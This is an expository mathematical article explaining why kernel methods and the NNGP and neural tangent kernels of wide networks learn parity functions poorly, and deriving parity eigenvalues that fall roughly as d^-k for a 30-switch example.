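# Why kernel methods struggle to learn parities and other high-order interactions

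## Kernels, wide networks and parity functions

A kernel method learns a function from examples. It predicts the label of a new input from a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training inputs, with the weights fitted to the training labels. The measure of similarity, called the kernel, does not change during training. Kernel methods matter to the theory of neural networks because a very wide network, trained under certain conditions, makes the same predictions as a kernel method whose kernel has an exact formula. However, kernel methods need very many examples to learn a function that depends on several input coordinates jointly. The simplest such function is a parity, the product of several coordinates that each equal +1 or −1.

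Suppose a panel has 30 switches, each either up (+1) or down (−1). The label is the product of four of them, say switches 3, 8, 17 and 26, so it is +1 when an even number of those four are down and −1 when an odd number are. The other 26 switches have no effect. A learner receives n labeled settings of the panel, drawn uniformly at random from the 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) possible settings, and must predict the labels of settings it has not seen. It is not told which four switches matter, and there are 27,405 ways to pick four from 30. In general, d is the number of inputs and k is the number that interact, so here d = 30 and k = 4.

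Two switches, x₁ and x₂, are enough to show where the difficulty comes from. Each is +1 when up and −1 when down, and the label is x₁x₂, which is +1 when the switches agree and −1 when they differ. This is the exclusive-or function, XOR, in the ±1 notation of *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011). If a weighted sum a + b·x₁ + c·x₂ reproduced this label, the two settings where the switches agree would give a + b + c = 1 and a − b − c = 1, so a = 1. The two settings where they differ would give a + b − c = −1 and a − b + c = −1, so a = −1. No weights satisfy both conditions. Matching only the sign of the label is also impossible, because a would have to be positive for the first pair and negative for the second. The least-squares fit over the four settings is a = b = c = 0, which predicts zero everywhere.

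With four switches, someone who knows only the positions of switches 3, 8 and 17 still has even odds of guessing the label, because switch 26 is up half the time. So the label is uncorrelated with every function of the panel that ignores at least one of the four. Always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 1, and a learner can't do better until it finds the product of all four.

One remedy is to supply products as extra inputs. XOR, for example, becomes trivial once x₁x₂ is an input. On the 30-switch panel, a learner that does not know which switches matter would need all 31,931 products of up to four switches (counting the constant 1), and this number grows quickly with d and k. Kernels let the learner use these products without listing them.

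### Kernel ridge regression

Let φ(x) be the list of features computed from an input x. A model that is linear in the features predicts f(x) = a·φ(x) for some weight vector a. The kernel is the inner product of two such lists, K(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), and it is often far cheaper to compute than the lists themselves. For two switches, take K(x, y) = (x·y)². Multiplying out and using x₁² = x₂² = 1 gives

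K(x, y) = 2 + 2·(x₁x₂)(y₁y₂),

so this kernel contains the XOR feature although its formula never mentions it. Any function K that is symmetric and positive semidefinite has such a feature list behind it, possibly an infinite one. Positive semidefinite means that the sum of c_i c_j K(X_i, X_j) over all pairs is never negative, whatever the inputs X_i and the numbers c_i.

Kernel ridge regression fits the weights by least squares with a penalty on their size. Write X₁, …, X_n for the training inputs and Y₁, …, Y_n for their labels. The method, in the form that Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, use, minimises

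Σ_i (Y_i − a·φ(X_i))² + δ·‖a‖².

The number δ is the ridge. The minimiser has a closed form, and two steps give it. First, any part of a that is perpendicular to all the training features φ(X_i) changes no training prediction and only adds to the penalty, so the best a is a combination c₁φ(X₁) + … + c_nφ(X_n). The prediction is then a sum of kernel values, f(x) = Σ_i c_i K(X_i, x). Second, putting this back into the objective leaves a quadratic problem in the n numbers c_i, with solution

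c = (G + δI)⁻¹ Y,

where G is the n-by-n table of kernel values between training inputs, I is the identity matrix and Y is the list of labels. The feature list has disappeared. With 10,000 examples the learner solves a 10,000-by-10,000 linear system whether K hides two features or infinitely many. With δ = 0, and G invertible, the fitted function passes exactly through every training label.

### Eigenfunctions, eigenvalues and the kernel norm

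The closed form gives the prediction but does not reveal which functions a kernel learns easily. For that one splits the kernel into parts. A kernel acts on a function f by averaging it against the similarity: the result at x is E[K(x, y) f(y)], the average running over random inputs y. An eigenfunction is a function that this operation merely multiplies by a constant, and the constant is its eigenvalue. The classical result here is Mercer's theorem, which Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, state in this form: a symmetric, positive semidefinite and bounded kernel equals

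K(x, y) = Σ_i λ_i f_i(x) f_i(y),

with eigenvalues λ_i ≥ 0 and eigenfunctions that are orthonormal, meaning that E[f_i(x) f_j(x)] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. The toy kernel above is already in this form. Its eigenfunctions 1 and x₁x₂ both have eigenvalue 2, and the single switches x₁ and x₂ have eigenvalue 0. The split depends on how the inputs are distributed as well as on the formula for K, so a kernel has no eigenvalues until someone says where the inputs come from. For the switch panel the distribution is uniform.

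The eigenvalues also fix the price of a function. The split amounts to a feature list with entries √λ_i · f_i(x). To produce the function f = Σ_i b_i f_i, the model must therefore put weight b_i/√λ_i on feature i, and the squared length of the weight vector comes to

‖f‖² = Σ_i b_i² / λ_i.

The square root of this quantity is the kernel norm of f. It is also called the RKHS norm, because the functions for which it is finite form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The ridge penalises the square of this norm. An eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1/100 has squared norm 100. A function that needs an eigenfunction of eigenvalue zero has no finite norm, which is why the toy kernel can learn XOR but never x₁.

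Mei and colleagues give a quick approximation of what the penalty does when n is so large that averages over the training set match averages over all inputs. Kernel ridge regression then recovers each eigenfunction's coefficient up to a factor

λ / (λ + δ/n).

If δ/n is 0.01, the method recovers an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.1 at 91 per cent of its true size, and one with eigenvalue 0.0001 at about 1 per cent. With fewer examples the factor has the same form, but a larger number replaces δ/n, so using δ/n overstates how much the method learns.

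### The kernels of wide networks

A neural network with one hidden layer computes N intermediate values, each by applying a fixed nonlinear function σ (the activation) to a weighted sum of the inputs, and outputs a weighted sum of them. The running example uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(z, 0). If training adjusts only the output weights and leaves the hidden weights at their random starting values, the network is a linear model on N random features, called a random-feature model. Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* introduced random features, built from random cosines and random grids, to speed up kernel methods. On a forest-cover dataset of 522,000 examples, ridge regression on random grid features took 25 minutes, compared with 44 hours for an exact kernel machine, and both reached 2.2 per cent error.

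The speed comes from replacing the kernel by a sample average. With hidden weights w₁, …, w_N drawn as independent standard Gaussians, the random-feature model is kernel ridge regression with the kernel

K_N(x, y) = (2/N) · Σ_j σ(w_j·x/√d) σ(w_j·y/√d).

The factor 2 is a convention for ReLU that makes the average of K_N(x, x) equal to 1. This kernel is random, and with N features it can express only an N-dimensional family of functions, whereas the space of all functions on 30 switches has 2^30 dimensions. As N grows, K_N converges to its expected value, which is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel or the conjugate kernel. The output of an infinitely wide network with random weights is a Gaussian process (a random function whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian) with this kernel as its covariance.

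Most networks train all their weights. For these the relevant object is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. Consider gradient descent in very small steps on half the squared training error. Each step moves every weight in proportion to its influence on the training outputs, so the output at any input x changes at the rate

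−Σ_i T(x, X_i) · (f(X_i) − Y_i),

where T(x, y) is the inner product of two gradients: the gradient of the output at x with respect to all the weights, and the same gradient at y. So far this is just the chain rule and holds for any network. The trouble is that T depends on the current weights, which are random at the start and move during training. Jacot and colleagues proved that both complications vanish as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. T converges to a fixed, non-random kernel, the NTK, and stays there while the network trains.

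A wide network can learn while its kernel stays fixed because it has so many weights that a minute change in each is enough to change the outputs at the training points substantially. The weights therefore stay close to their starting values, where a first-order Taylor expansion of the network in its weights is accurate. That expansion is a linear model whose features are the gradients at initialisation. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026, *Lecture notes*) describe this "lazy learning" with both the NNGP kernel and the NTK.

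Jacot and colleagues assumed a smooth activation and a finite training time. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) covers ReLU networks, whose activation is not smooth, trained to convergence. It shows that if such a network is sufficiently wide and its output is scaled down so that it starts near zero, its final prediction is within any chosen ε of kernel regression with the NTK and no ridge. The required width is an unspecified polynomial in the number of examples and other quantities, so the theorem does not settle whether a network of practical size is wide enough.

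In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the NTK of an 11-layer convolutional network classified 77.4 per cent of test images correctly, while the finite network reached 82.9 per cent. So the kernel accounts for much of the network's performance, but not all of it. Zhao (2026) makes a similar distinction in theory in *From Approximation to Emergence*. A theorem about lazy training can explain why a wide network converges without explaining feature learning, the adaptation of the hidden layers to the target.

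The two kernels therefore answer to different training procedures. Training the last layer alone corresponds to the NNGP kernel, and training every layer in the lazy regime corresponds to the NTK. Both have a recursion that builds them one layer at a time. Write Σ and Θ for the NNGP kernel and the NTK of a network so far, and Σ⁺ and Θ⁺ for the same kernels after one more hidden layer. Both recursions start from the plain inner product, Σ(x, y) = Θ(x, y) = x·y/d. Let u and v be two jointly Gaussian numbers with mean zero, variances Σ(x, x) and Σ(y, y), and covariance Σ(x, y). For ReLU networks without bias terms, in the normalisation of Arora and colleagues,

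Σ⁺(x, y) = 2·E[σ(u) σ(v)]

D(x, y) = 2·E[σ′(u) σ′(v)]

Θ⁺(x, y) = Σ⁺(x, y) + Θ(x, y)·D(x, y).

The first line describes how the signal passes through a random layer. Each hidden unit sums many random terms, so its values at x and y are close to Gaussian, and the covariance of one layer determines that of the next. Jacot and colleagues point out that in the third line, the term Σ⁺ comes from training the last layer and the product Θ·D comes from training the layers below it. A random bias in each layer would add a constant to Σ at every step.

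For ReLU the Gaussian averages have closed forms, which Yang and Salman take from earlier work by Cho and Saul. Put t = x·y/d, the normalised agreement between two panel settings. After one hidden layer the NNGP kernel is

Φ(t) = (√(1 − t²) + t·(π − arccos t)) / π,

and the NTK is

Φ(t) = (√(1 − t²) + 2t·(π − arccos t)) / π.

Both depend on the two inputs only through t. Kernels of the form K(x, y) = Φ(x·y/d), for inputs of equal length, are dot-product kernels, and every fully connected network of this type produces one on the switch panel, whatever its depth. If two settings differ in m of the 30 switches, then t = 1 − 2m/30, and the kernels take these values:

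| Switches that differ | t | NNGP kernel | NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.60 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 30 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the NNGP kernel has the value 0.94 whether switch 3 or switch 1 is flipped, even though flipping switch 3 reverses the label and flipping switch 1 doesn't. The kernel's value depends only on how many switches differ, not on which ones.

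### Parities as a basis

The eigenfunctions of these kernels are the parities. For a set S of switches, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the x_i with i in S, and for the empty set it is the constant 1. With d switches there are 2^d parities, one for each set. The overlap of two functions f and g is the average E[f(x) g(x)] over uniformly random settings. *Introduction to Boolean Analysis* (2025) proves in a few lines that the parities are orthonormal, using the fact that x_i² = 1. Multiplying χ_S by χ_T cancels every switch in both sets and leaves the parity of the switches in exactly one of them. If S and T are the same set, the product is 1 everywhere. If they differ, at least one switch is left, and since the switches are independent and each averages to zero, the product averages to zero.

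A function on the panel is a list of 2^d values, so the space of all such functions has 2^d dimensions, and the 2^d orthonormal parities form a basis for it. Every function of the switches can therefore be written as a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way, and the coefficient on χ_S is the average E[f(x) χ_S(x)]. By Parseval's theorem, the squared coefficients add up to E[f(x)²]. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2021) builds on this to define a function's weight at degree k as the sum of its squared coefficients on parities of k inputs.

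The majority of three switches makes a good example. Its value agrees with switch 1 in six of the eight settings and disagrees in two, so the coefficient on x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2, and likewise for x₂ and x₃. It agrees with the product x₁x₂x₃ in two settings and disagrees in six, which gives −1/2. The constant and the three pairs get zero, because majority changes sign when all the switches flip and they do not. The expansion is

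maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃).

Three quarters of the weight is on single switches and one quarter is on a three-way parity. A learner that finds the single-switch part but misses the parity still gets the sign of the label right in every setting, with a mean squared error of 1/4. The four-switch label has no simpler part to learn, because its expansion has coefficient 1 on the parity of switches 3, 8, 17 and 26 and 0 on the other 2^30 − 1 parities.

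Yang and Salman proved that on uniformly distributed ±1 inputs, every parity is an eigenfunction of every dot-product kernel, and its eigenvalue depends only on how many inputs it multiplies. All 27,405 parities of four out of 30 switches therefore share one eigenvalue, μ₄. In general, with d inputs, the eigenvalue μ_k of a k-input parity falls roughly as d^-k. The squared kernel norm of the four-switch label is 1/μ₄, and μ₄ also affects how much ridge regression shrinks the label. How large is μ₄ for 30 switches and a ReLU network, and how does a small value affect the number of examples, random features and training time needed?

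## What counts as a high-order interaction

The eigenvalue of a parity depends only on k. For the label on the 30-switch panel, k = 4 is the number of switches the label depends on, the number that interact, the degree of the polynomial x₃x₈x₁₇x₂₆, and what many papers call the label's frequency. For most other functions these four numbers differ. With a kernel of the form Φ(x·y/d), how hard a function is to learn depends on its degree, so a function of many inputs can be easy to learn and a function of two inputs can be hard.

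### Dependence, order and degree on ±1 inputs

A function depends on an input if changing that input changes its value in at least one setting. Interaction order asks something stricter, namely whether the dependence splits into separate pieces. The average of all 30 switches depends on every one of them, but it is a sum of 30 functions of one switch each, so its order is 1. For two inputs there is a simple test. Pick two values for each input, a and a′ for the first, b and b′ for the second, and compute

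f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′).

Every sum g(x₁) + h(x₂) gives zero. The product x₁x₂, with a = b = 1 and a′ = b′ = −1, gives 4.

The degree of a function on the panel is the size of the largest parity in its expansion. Since x_i² = 1, higher powers never appear (x₁³x₂ is x₁x₂), so degree equals interaction order. O'Donnell defines degree as the smallest k for which the function is a linear combination of functions of k inputs each, which is the same as interaction order.

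Degree can still be smaller than the number of inputs, even when the label is always +1 or −1. Take a selector: if switch 1 is up, the label copies switch 2, and otherwise it copies switch 3. Its expansion is

½(x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ − x₁x₃),

so it depends on three switches and has degree 2. Bun (2022), in *Spectral Concentration and Learning*, gives a function of k inputs degree k, but k is only the upper limit.

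Degree can also mislead because it is the size of the largest interaction in a function, however little weight that interaction has. The majority of three switches has degree 3, yet three quarters of its weight is on single switches. With more switches, this share falls only slightly, toward 2/π, or about 64 per cent. Let n be an odd number of switches. By symmetry, every single switch has the same coefficient a, and n·a is the average of the majority times the sum of the switches, which equals the average absolute value of that sum. For large n, the sum is close to a Gaussian with variance n, so n·a is about √(2n/π), and the weight on single switches, n·a², is about 2/π. For 29 switches, the exact share is 64.8 per cent, so the majority is close to a weighted sum even though it depends on 29 inputs and has degree 29.

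Above degree 1, the majority function's Fourier weight decreases slowly. O'Donnell gives its limits as the number of inputs grows as 0.637, 0.106, 0.048 and 0.028 at degrees 1, 3, 5 and 7, and zero at even degrees. The weight above degree k is roughly 0.51/√k, so about a tenth of the total is above degree 25.

Majority is also about as close to linear as a ±1 label can be when no single input has a large coefficient. *A Sharp Small-Coefficient Variant of Khintchine's Inequality and the Sharp π/2 Theorem* (2026) shows that if no single-input coefficient exceeds θ in size, then for small θ the weight on single inputs is at most 2/π plus a constant times θ². This improves an older bound that had θ in place of θ². Any such label therefore has roughly 36 per cent or more of its weight in its constant term or in interactions.

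The AND function spreads its weight differently. Let the label be 1 when four given switches are all up and 0 otherwise. Then

AND = (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · (1 + x₃)/2 · (1 + x₄)/2,

and multiplying out gives every one of the 16 parities of those switches the coefficient 1/16. For k switches the coefficient is 2^-k on every subset. Leaving out the constant, the four-switch AND has 4 singles, 6 pairs, 4 triples and 1 four-way product, all equally weighted. The four-way parity that makes up the whole of the panel's label makes up only a fifteenth of the variance here.

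As k grows, most subsets have about k/2 members, so the AND of 20 switches has nearly all its weight at degrees around 10. But it equals 1 in only about one setting in a million, so always predicting 0 gives an average squared error of about one millionth. Whether this target counts as hard depends on whether one divides the error by the target's variance, as the table does.

| Function | Inputs it depends on | Degree | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 and up |
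|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 switches | 30 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Selector | 3 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of 3 | 3 | 3 | 75% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Majority of 29 | 29 | 29 | 65% | 0 | 11% | 24% |
| AND of 4 | 4 | 4 | 27% | 40% | 27% | 7% |
| Parity of 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last four columns give shares of the variance, rounded.

### Degree when inputs take many values

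Once an input can take more than two values, its square is no longer constant and degree separates from interaction order. Suppose each input z_i is an independent standard Gaussian. The functions that replace the parities are products of Hermite polynomials, which one obtains by making the powers 1, z, z², … orthonormal one after another:

h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6, h₄ = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24.

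Each product has a number of coordinates and a total degree. A term that involves q coordinates, each with degree at most m, has a total degree between q and q·m. *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels* (Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas, 2026) explicitly distinguishes the two quantities and uses them to decompose trained classifiers, because two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can have very different shares of their squared kernel norm in interactions.

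Compare h₄(z₁) with z₁z₂z₃z₄. Both have degree 4. The first is a curve in one variable, with interaction order 1, and the second has order 4. With 30 inputs there are 40,920 terms of degree 4:

| Interaction order | Example | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₄(z₁) | 30 |
| 2 | h₂(z₁)h₂(z₂) | 1,305 |
| 3 | h₂(z₁)z₂z₃ | 12,180 |
| 4 | z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 27,405 |

About two thirds of the degree-four monomials in 30 inputs are products of four different inputs, so their order is also four. With 1,000 inputs the share is almost 99 per cent, which is probably why papers on high-dimensional kernels use "degree" and "order" interchangeably. The distinction hardly matters when counting terms, but it can matter for a particular target.

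### Frequency

In ordinary Fourier analysis, frequency measures how fast a function oscillates. By this definition, cos(20z₁) has a high frequency but interaction order 1, while z₁z₂z₃z₄ does not oscillate and has order 4. A smooth, slowly varying function can therefore be a high-order interaction.

Frequency does have a link to degree. O'Donnell defines the Hermite polynomials by the identity

exp(tz − t²/2) = Σ_j (t^j/√(j!)) · h_j(z).

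Replacing t by iω turns the left side into a wave, so cos(ωz) has weight e^(−ω²)·ω^(2j)/j! at each even degree j, and the same formula gives the weight of sin(ωz) at each odd degree. Together these weights are the probabilities of a Poisson distribution with mean ω². The typical degree grows as the square of the frequency, however many coordinates the wave involves. A wave with ω = 2 is centred on degree 4, and one with ω = 20 on degree 400. For example, cos(2z₁) has interaction order 1 and cos(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄) has order 4, but both have frequency 2, since the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has length 2, so their weights are identical at every degree.

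The literature on parities uses the word "frequency" in another sense. Yang and Salman call the degree of a parity its frequency, and Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, describe a parity of k inputs as the analogue of a Fourier coefficient with "frequency" k. If we write each switch as b = 0 for up and b = 1 for down, the panel's label is cos(π(b₃ + b₈ + b₁₇ + b₂₆)), which is a wave. Its frequency along each coordinate is either 0 or π, so apart from which coordinates they involve, parities differ only in how many coordinates have frequency π, which is the degree.

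### Why the kernel sorts functions by degree

A rotation of the inputs leaves x·y unchanged, so a dot-product kernel has the same value on two rotated inputs as on the originals. Rotate the training set and the test inputs together and the predictions stay exactly the same. A function and its rotated copy therefore have the same kernel norm. This limits what the kernel can prefer, because a rotation can turn an interaction into something that is not one. Put

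u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2,

which turns the first two axes by 45 degrees (and reflects one of them). Then

x₁x₂ = (u² − v²)/2.

Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the product x₁x₂ into (x₁² − x₂²)/2, a sum of functions of one coordinate each. Rotation doesn't change a dot-product kernel, so the two functions have the same norm under any such kernel, even though only the first contains an interaction.

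The same thing happens at degree 4, with a bit more algebra. Consider the eight directions (x₁ ± x₂ ± x₃ ± x₄)/2. Call the four with an even number of minus signs u₁, …, u₄ and the four with an odd number v₁, …, v₄. Then

x₁x₂x₃x₄ = (1/12) · (Σ u_i⁴ − Σ v_i⁴).

At x = (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, the u terms add to 16 and the v terms to 4, and (16 − 4)/12 = 1. Each group of four is itself a set of perpendicular axes, so Σu_i² = Σv_i². The quadratic and constant parts of h₄ therefore cancel, which leaves

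x₁x₂x₃x₄ = (1/√6) · (Σ h₄(u_i) − Σ h₄(v_i)).

The four-way product is a signed sum of eight rotated copies of the one-coordinate polynomial h₄(x₁). All eight copies have the same kernel norm, so for any number of inputs, the norm of the product is at most 8/√6, about 3.3, times the norm of h₄(x₁). If the kernel could easily learn fourth-degree polynomials in single coordinates, it could also easily learn four-way interactions, but both are hard for it.

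Xiao (2022), in *Eigenspace Restructuring*, gives an example that separates degree from dependence. On a sphere in 10 dimensions, compare x₂x₃x₅ with x₆x₇(x₆² − x₇²). The second function depends on only two inputs, but its degree is 4. The kernels of fully connected networks learn it last, since a target of degree r takes on the order of d^r examples, roughly 10,000 here against 1,000 for the three-way product. (Convolutional kernels, which do tell some interactions apart, can learn it with far fewer.)

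The switch panel is not symmetric under rotation, because most rotations move its corners to points that are not settings of the switches. It is still symmetric under swapping and flipping switches, which is enough to give all parities of the same size the same eigenvalue. The panel has no powers to confuse with interactions, so the missing rotational symmetry does not matter here. Yang and Salman also proved that the leading distinct eigenvalues for the panel, the sphere and Gaussian inputs agree to leading order as d grows.

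For real data, which are not spherically distributed, the evidence is partly empirical. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) proposes that all rotation-invariant kernels have approximately the same eigenfunctions, which are multivariate Hermite polynomials fitted to the covariance of the data. Its theorems cover Gaussian data as the kernel becomes wide, but the approximation also held well on several image datasets. *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions* (2021) concludes that, in high dimensions, rotational invariance also restricts the average fitted function to a polynomial.

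This does not hold for all kernels. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues build a kernel by multiplying one-coordinate kernels. With 6 inputs and degrees up to 5 in each, it contains 46,656 equally weighted terms. Rotating the inputs changes this kernel, and it does not penalise degree under the input distribution that defines its polynomials.

### Targets with weight at high degree

Most targets mix degrees, so we group the expansion of f by degree, f = f₀ + f₁ + f₂ + …. The parts are orthogonal, so their squared errors add. For a large training set, kernel ridge regression shrinks each part by its own factor. Suppose, for illustration, that it multiplies the degree-1 part by 0.95, the degree-2 part by 0.60, the degree-3 part by 0.10 and the degree-4 part by 0.01. A part that holds a share w of the variance and is multiplied by r adds w(1 − r)² to the error, measured as a fraction of the variance.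 The error is then 0.20 for the majority of three, 0.35 for the AND of four and 0.98 for the parity of four.

The numbers differ this much with the same kernel and the same data because the targets have their weight at different degrees. Targets with much of their weight at high degree are hard to learn, and a parity is the extreme case. Such targets are not rare among all functions. If a fair coin decides the label of each of the 2^30 panel settings, the expected weight on each parity is 2^-30, so the 31,931 parities of up to four switches together hold about 0.003 per cent of the total. Targets that people care about are presumably less random, and many may be closer to majority than to parity. For any target, the kernel norm depends only on the weight at each degree and on the eigenvalues μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on.

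## How a parity's eigenvalue is computed, and why it falls as d^-k

For 30 switches and one hidden ReLU layer, the eigenvalue μ₄ of the four-switch label is about 4.6 × 10^-7. We can calculate it using only the kernel's power series and some counting, and the same calculation shows why the eigenvalue shrinks as d grows.

### Every parity is an eigenfunction

Multiplying two settings x and y of the panel switch by switch gives a setting z with z_i = x_i·y_i, which is +1 where x and y agree and −1 where they differ. The inner product x·y is the sum of the entries of z, so a dot-product kernel depends on x and y only through z. Since y_i² = 1, a parity also factors as χ_S(x) = χ_S(z)·χ_S(y).

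Now apply the kernel to χ_S by averaging over x with y held fixed. The factor χ_S(y) does not depend on x and comes out of the average:

E_x[K(x, y) χ_S(x)] = χ_S(y) · E_x[Φ((z₁ + … + z_d)/d) · χ_S(z)].

As x runs uniformly over all settings, so does z, whatever y is. The last average is therefore a constant, so χ_S is an eigenfunction and the constant is its eigenvalue:

μ_k = E_z[χ_S(z) · Φ((z₁ + … + z_d)/d)].

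Yang and Salman prove that the eigenvalue depends on S only through its size k by noting that renumbering the switches leaves the sum unchanged. The 2^d parities span every function on the panel, so they form a complete set of eigenfunctions. Any weighted sum of parities of the same order is also an eigenfunction with the same eigenvalue. *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods* (2021) accordingly treats all the order-k parities as one eigenspace of an inner-product kernel.

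The proof needs uniform inputs so that z is uniform for every y. If switch 3 were up 90 per cent of the time, the distribution of z would depend on y, and we could not factor out the constant.

We can check the formula on the kernel (x·y)² with two switches, where Φ(t) = 4t² and μ₂ = E[z₁z₂(z₁ + z₂)²]. The two entries agree half the time, and then z₁z₂ = 1 and (z₁ + z₂)² = 4. When they differ, z₁ + z₂ = 0. The average is therefore 4 · ½ = 2, which matches the eigenvalue we found for XOR earlier by expanding the kernel.

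In principle, the formula gives the eigenvalue for any d. Φ takes only d + 1 different values on the panel, one for each number of −1 entries in z, so μ₄ for 30 switches is a sum of 31 terms. The positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and the largest is about 1.8 × 10^-4, almost 400 times μ₄. The power series shows why μ₄ is so small, which the sum does not.

### Counting the products that reduce to a parity

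Write Φ(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t² + …. For the NNGP kernel or NTK of a fully connected network, Yang and Salman proved that no coefficient is negative and that together they add up to Φ(1). Each power of t contributes separately to the eigenvalue, so it is enough to look at

t^m = (z₁ + … + z_d)^m / d^m.

Multiplying out the numerator gives d^m products, one for each ordered list of m switches with repeats allowed. Every such product collapses to a parity, because z_i² = 1 removes repeated switches in pairs. With d = 30, the list (3, 8, 5, 17, 5, 26) gives z₃z₈z₁₇z₂₆, the parity in the panel's label. Since different parities are uncorrelated, averaging against χ_S keeps exactly the lists that collapse to χ_S. If N_m is the number of these lists, then

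μ_k = Σ_m a_m · N_m / d^m.

A list counts toward N_m when each switch in S appears an odd number of times and every other switch an even number of times. Lists shorter than k cannot contain all of S. Lists of length k must contain each switch of S exactly once, which allows k! orderings. Lists of length k + 1 have one switch too many and no partner for it, so N_{k+1} = 0. The series therefore starts with

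μ_k ≈ k! · a_k · d^-k,

and the next contribution comes from the power k + 2.

A list of length k + 2 contains S plus one extra pair, which can come from any of about d switches. But the denominator also grows by a factor of d², so the new term is smaller than the first by a factor of order d. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) extends this calculation to all powers. The m-th power contributes a term of order d^(−(m+k)/2) to the eigenvalue of an order-k parity, and the eigenvalue equals k!·a_k·d^-k up to an error of order d^-(k+1). The result requires only that Φ be Lipschitz (with bounded slope) and analytic near zero, so it is not limited to kernels of networks.

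### The eigenvalue of the four-switch label

For the NNGP kernel of one hidden ReLU layer without bias, Φ(t) = (√(1 − t²) + t·(π − arccos t))/π, the series is easiest to get from the derivatives, which are simpler than the function:

Φ′(t) = (π − arccos t)/π and Φ″(t) = 1/(π√(1 − t²)).

Expanding 1/√(1 − t²) as 1 + t²/2 + 3t⁴/8 + … and integrating twice, with Φ(0) = 1/π and Φ′(0) = 1/2, gives

Φ(t) = 1/π + t/2 + t²/(2π) + t⁴/(24π) + t⁶/(80π) + 5t⁸/(896π) + ….

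So a₄ = 1/(24π), or about 0.0133. There are 4! = 24 lists of length four, and the leading term is

24 · 1/(24π) / 30⁴ = 0.3183 / 810,000 = 3.93 × 10^-7.

In a list of length six, the extra pair comes from either an irrelevant switch that appears twice or a relevant switch that appears three times instead of once. The 26 irrelevant switches give 26 · 6!/2! = 9,360 lists and the four relevant ones give 4 · 6!/3! = 480, for a total of 9,840. Length eight works the same way with two extra pairs.

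| Power m | Coefficient a_m | Lists N_m | Contribution to μ₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01326 | 24 | 3.93 × 10^-7 |
| 6 | 0.00398 | 9,840 | 0.54 × 10^-7 |
| 8 | 0.00178 | 3,677,184 | 0.10 × 10^-7 |
| 10 and up | | | 0.03 × 10^-7 |
| Total | | | 4.60 × 10^-7 |

The leading term is about 15 per cent too small. The error is larger at order 6, where it gives 3.9 × 10^-9 and the full series gives 6.2 × 10^-9, because the number of ways to place an extra pair grows with k. The approximation is meant for fixed k and large d, and 30 inputs is not very large.

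The label's squared kernel norm, 1/μ₄, is about 2.2 million. A single switch has eigenvalue exactly 1/60, so its squared norm is 60.

### The limit as d grows

As d grows with k fixed, the correction terms vanish and d^k·μ_k tends to k!·a_k, which is the k-th derivative of Φ at zero. Yang and Salman state their limit theorem in terms of this derivative and prove it using finite differences.

Fix all the switches except one member i of S. For any smooth function F, the average of z_i·F(z_i) over z_i = ±1 is (F(1) − F(−1))/2. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals the average of F′(u) over a number u drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Here F is Φ with z_i/d inside it, so its derivative carries a factor 1/d. Doing this for each of the k switches in S gives an exact identity,

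μ_k = d^-k · E[Φ^(k)(T)],

where Φ^(k) is the k-th derivative and T is 1/d times the sum of k uniform numbers and the other d − k switches. Each interacting switch costs one factor of 1/d, since a single switch moves the kernel's argument by only 2/d, and the parity responds only to the part of Φ that survives k successive differences.

As d grows, T concentrates at zero by the law of large numbers, which leaves Φ^(k)(0). For ReLU the higher derivatives are infinite at t = ±1, but Yang and Salman show that this does not affect the limit, because T comes near ±1 only when almost all the switches agree, and the probability of that falls exponentially with d. On the panel T has a standard deviation of 0.17. The fourth derivative of Φ is smallest at zero and about 15 per cent larger one standard deviation away, which is roughly how much the leading term underestimates the eigenvalue.

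As d grows, d^k times the eigenvalue tends to the same number for inputs on the sphere and Gaussian inputs as it does in the panel. On the sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, polynomials that play the role of parities. Yang and Salman give their eigenvalues as a series in the derivatives of Φ at zero. For order 4, the leading term has d(d + 2)(d + 4)(d + 6) in the denominator where the panel has d⁴. For Gaussian inputs, the kernel also depends on the lengths of x and y, and the theorem concerns the largest eigenvalue at each degree. For the ReLU kernel without bias, this largest eigenvalue equals the sphere's eigenvalue exactly.

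The agreement is still rough at d = 30, where their series gives 3.1 × 10^-7 on the sphere, compared with 4.6 × 10^-7 on the panel. With a different activation, the error function, Yang and Salman found numerically that the eigenvalues up to order 5 were very close across all three distributions by d = 128.

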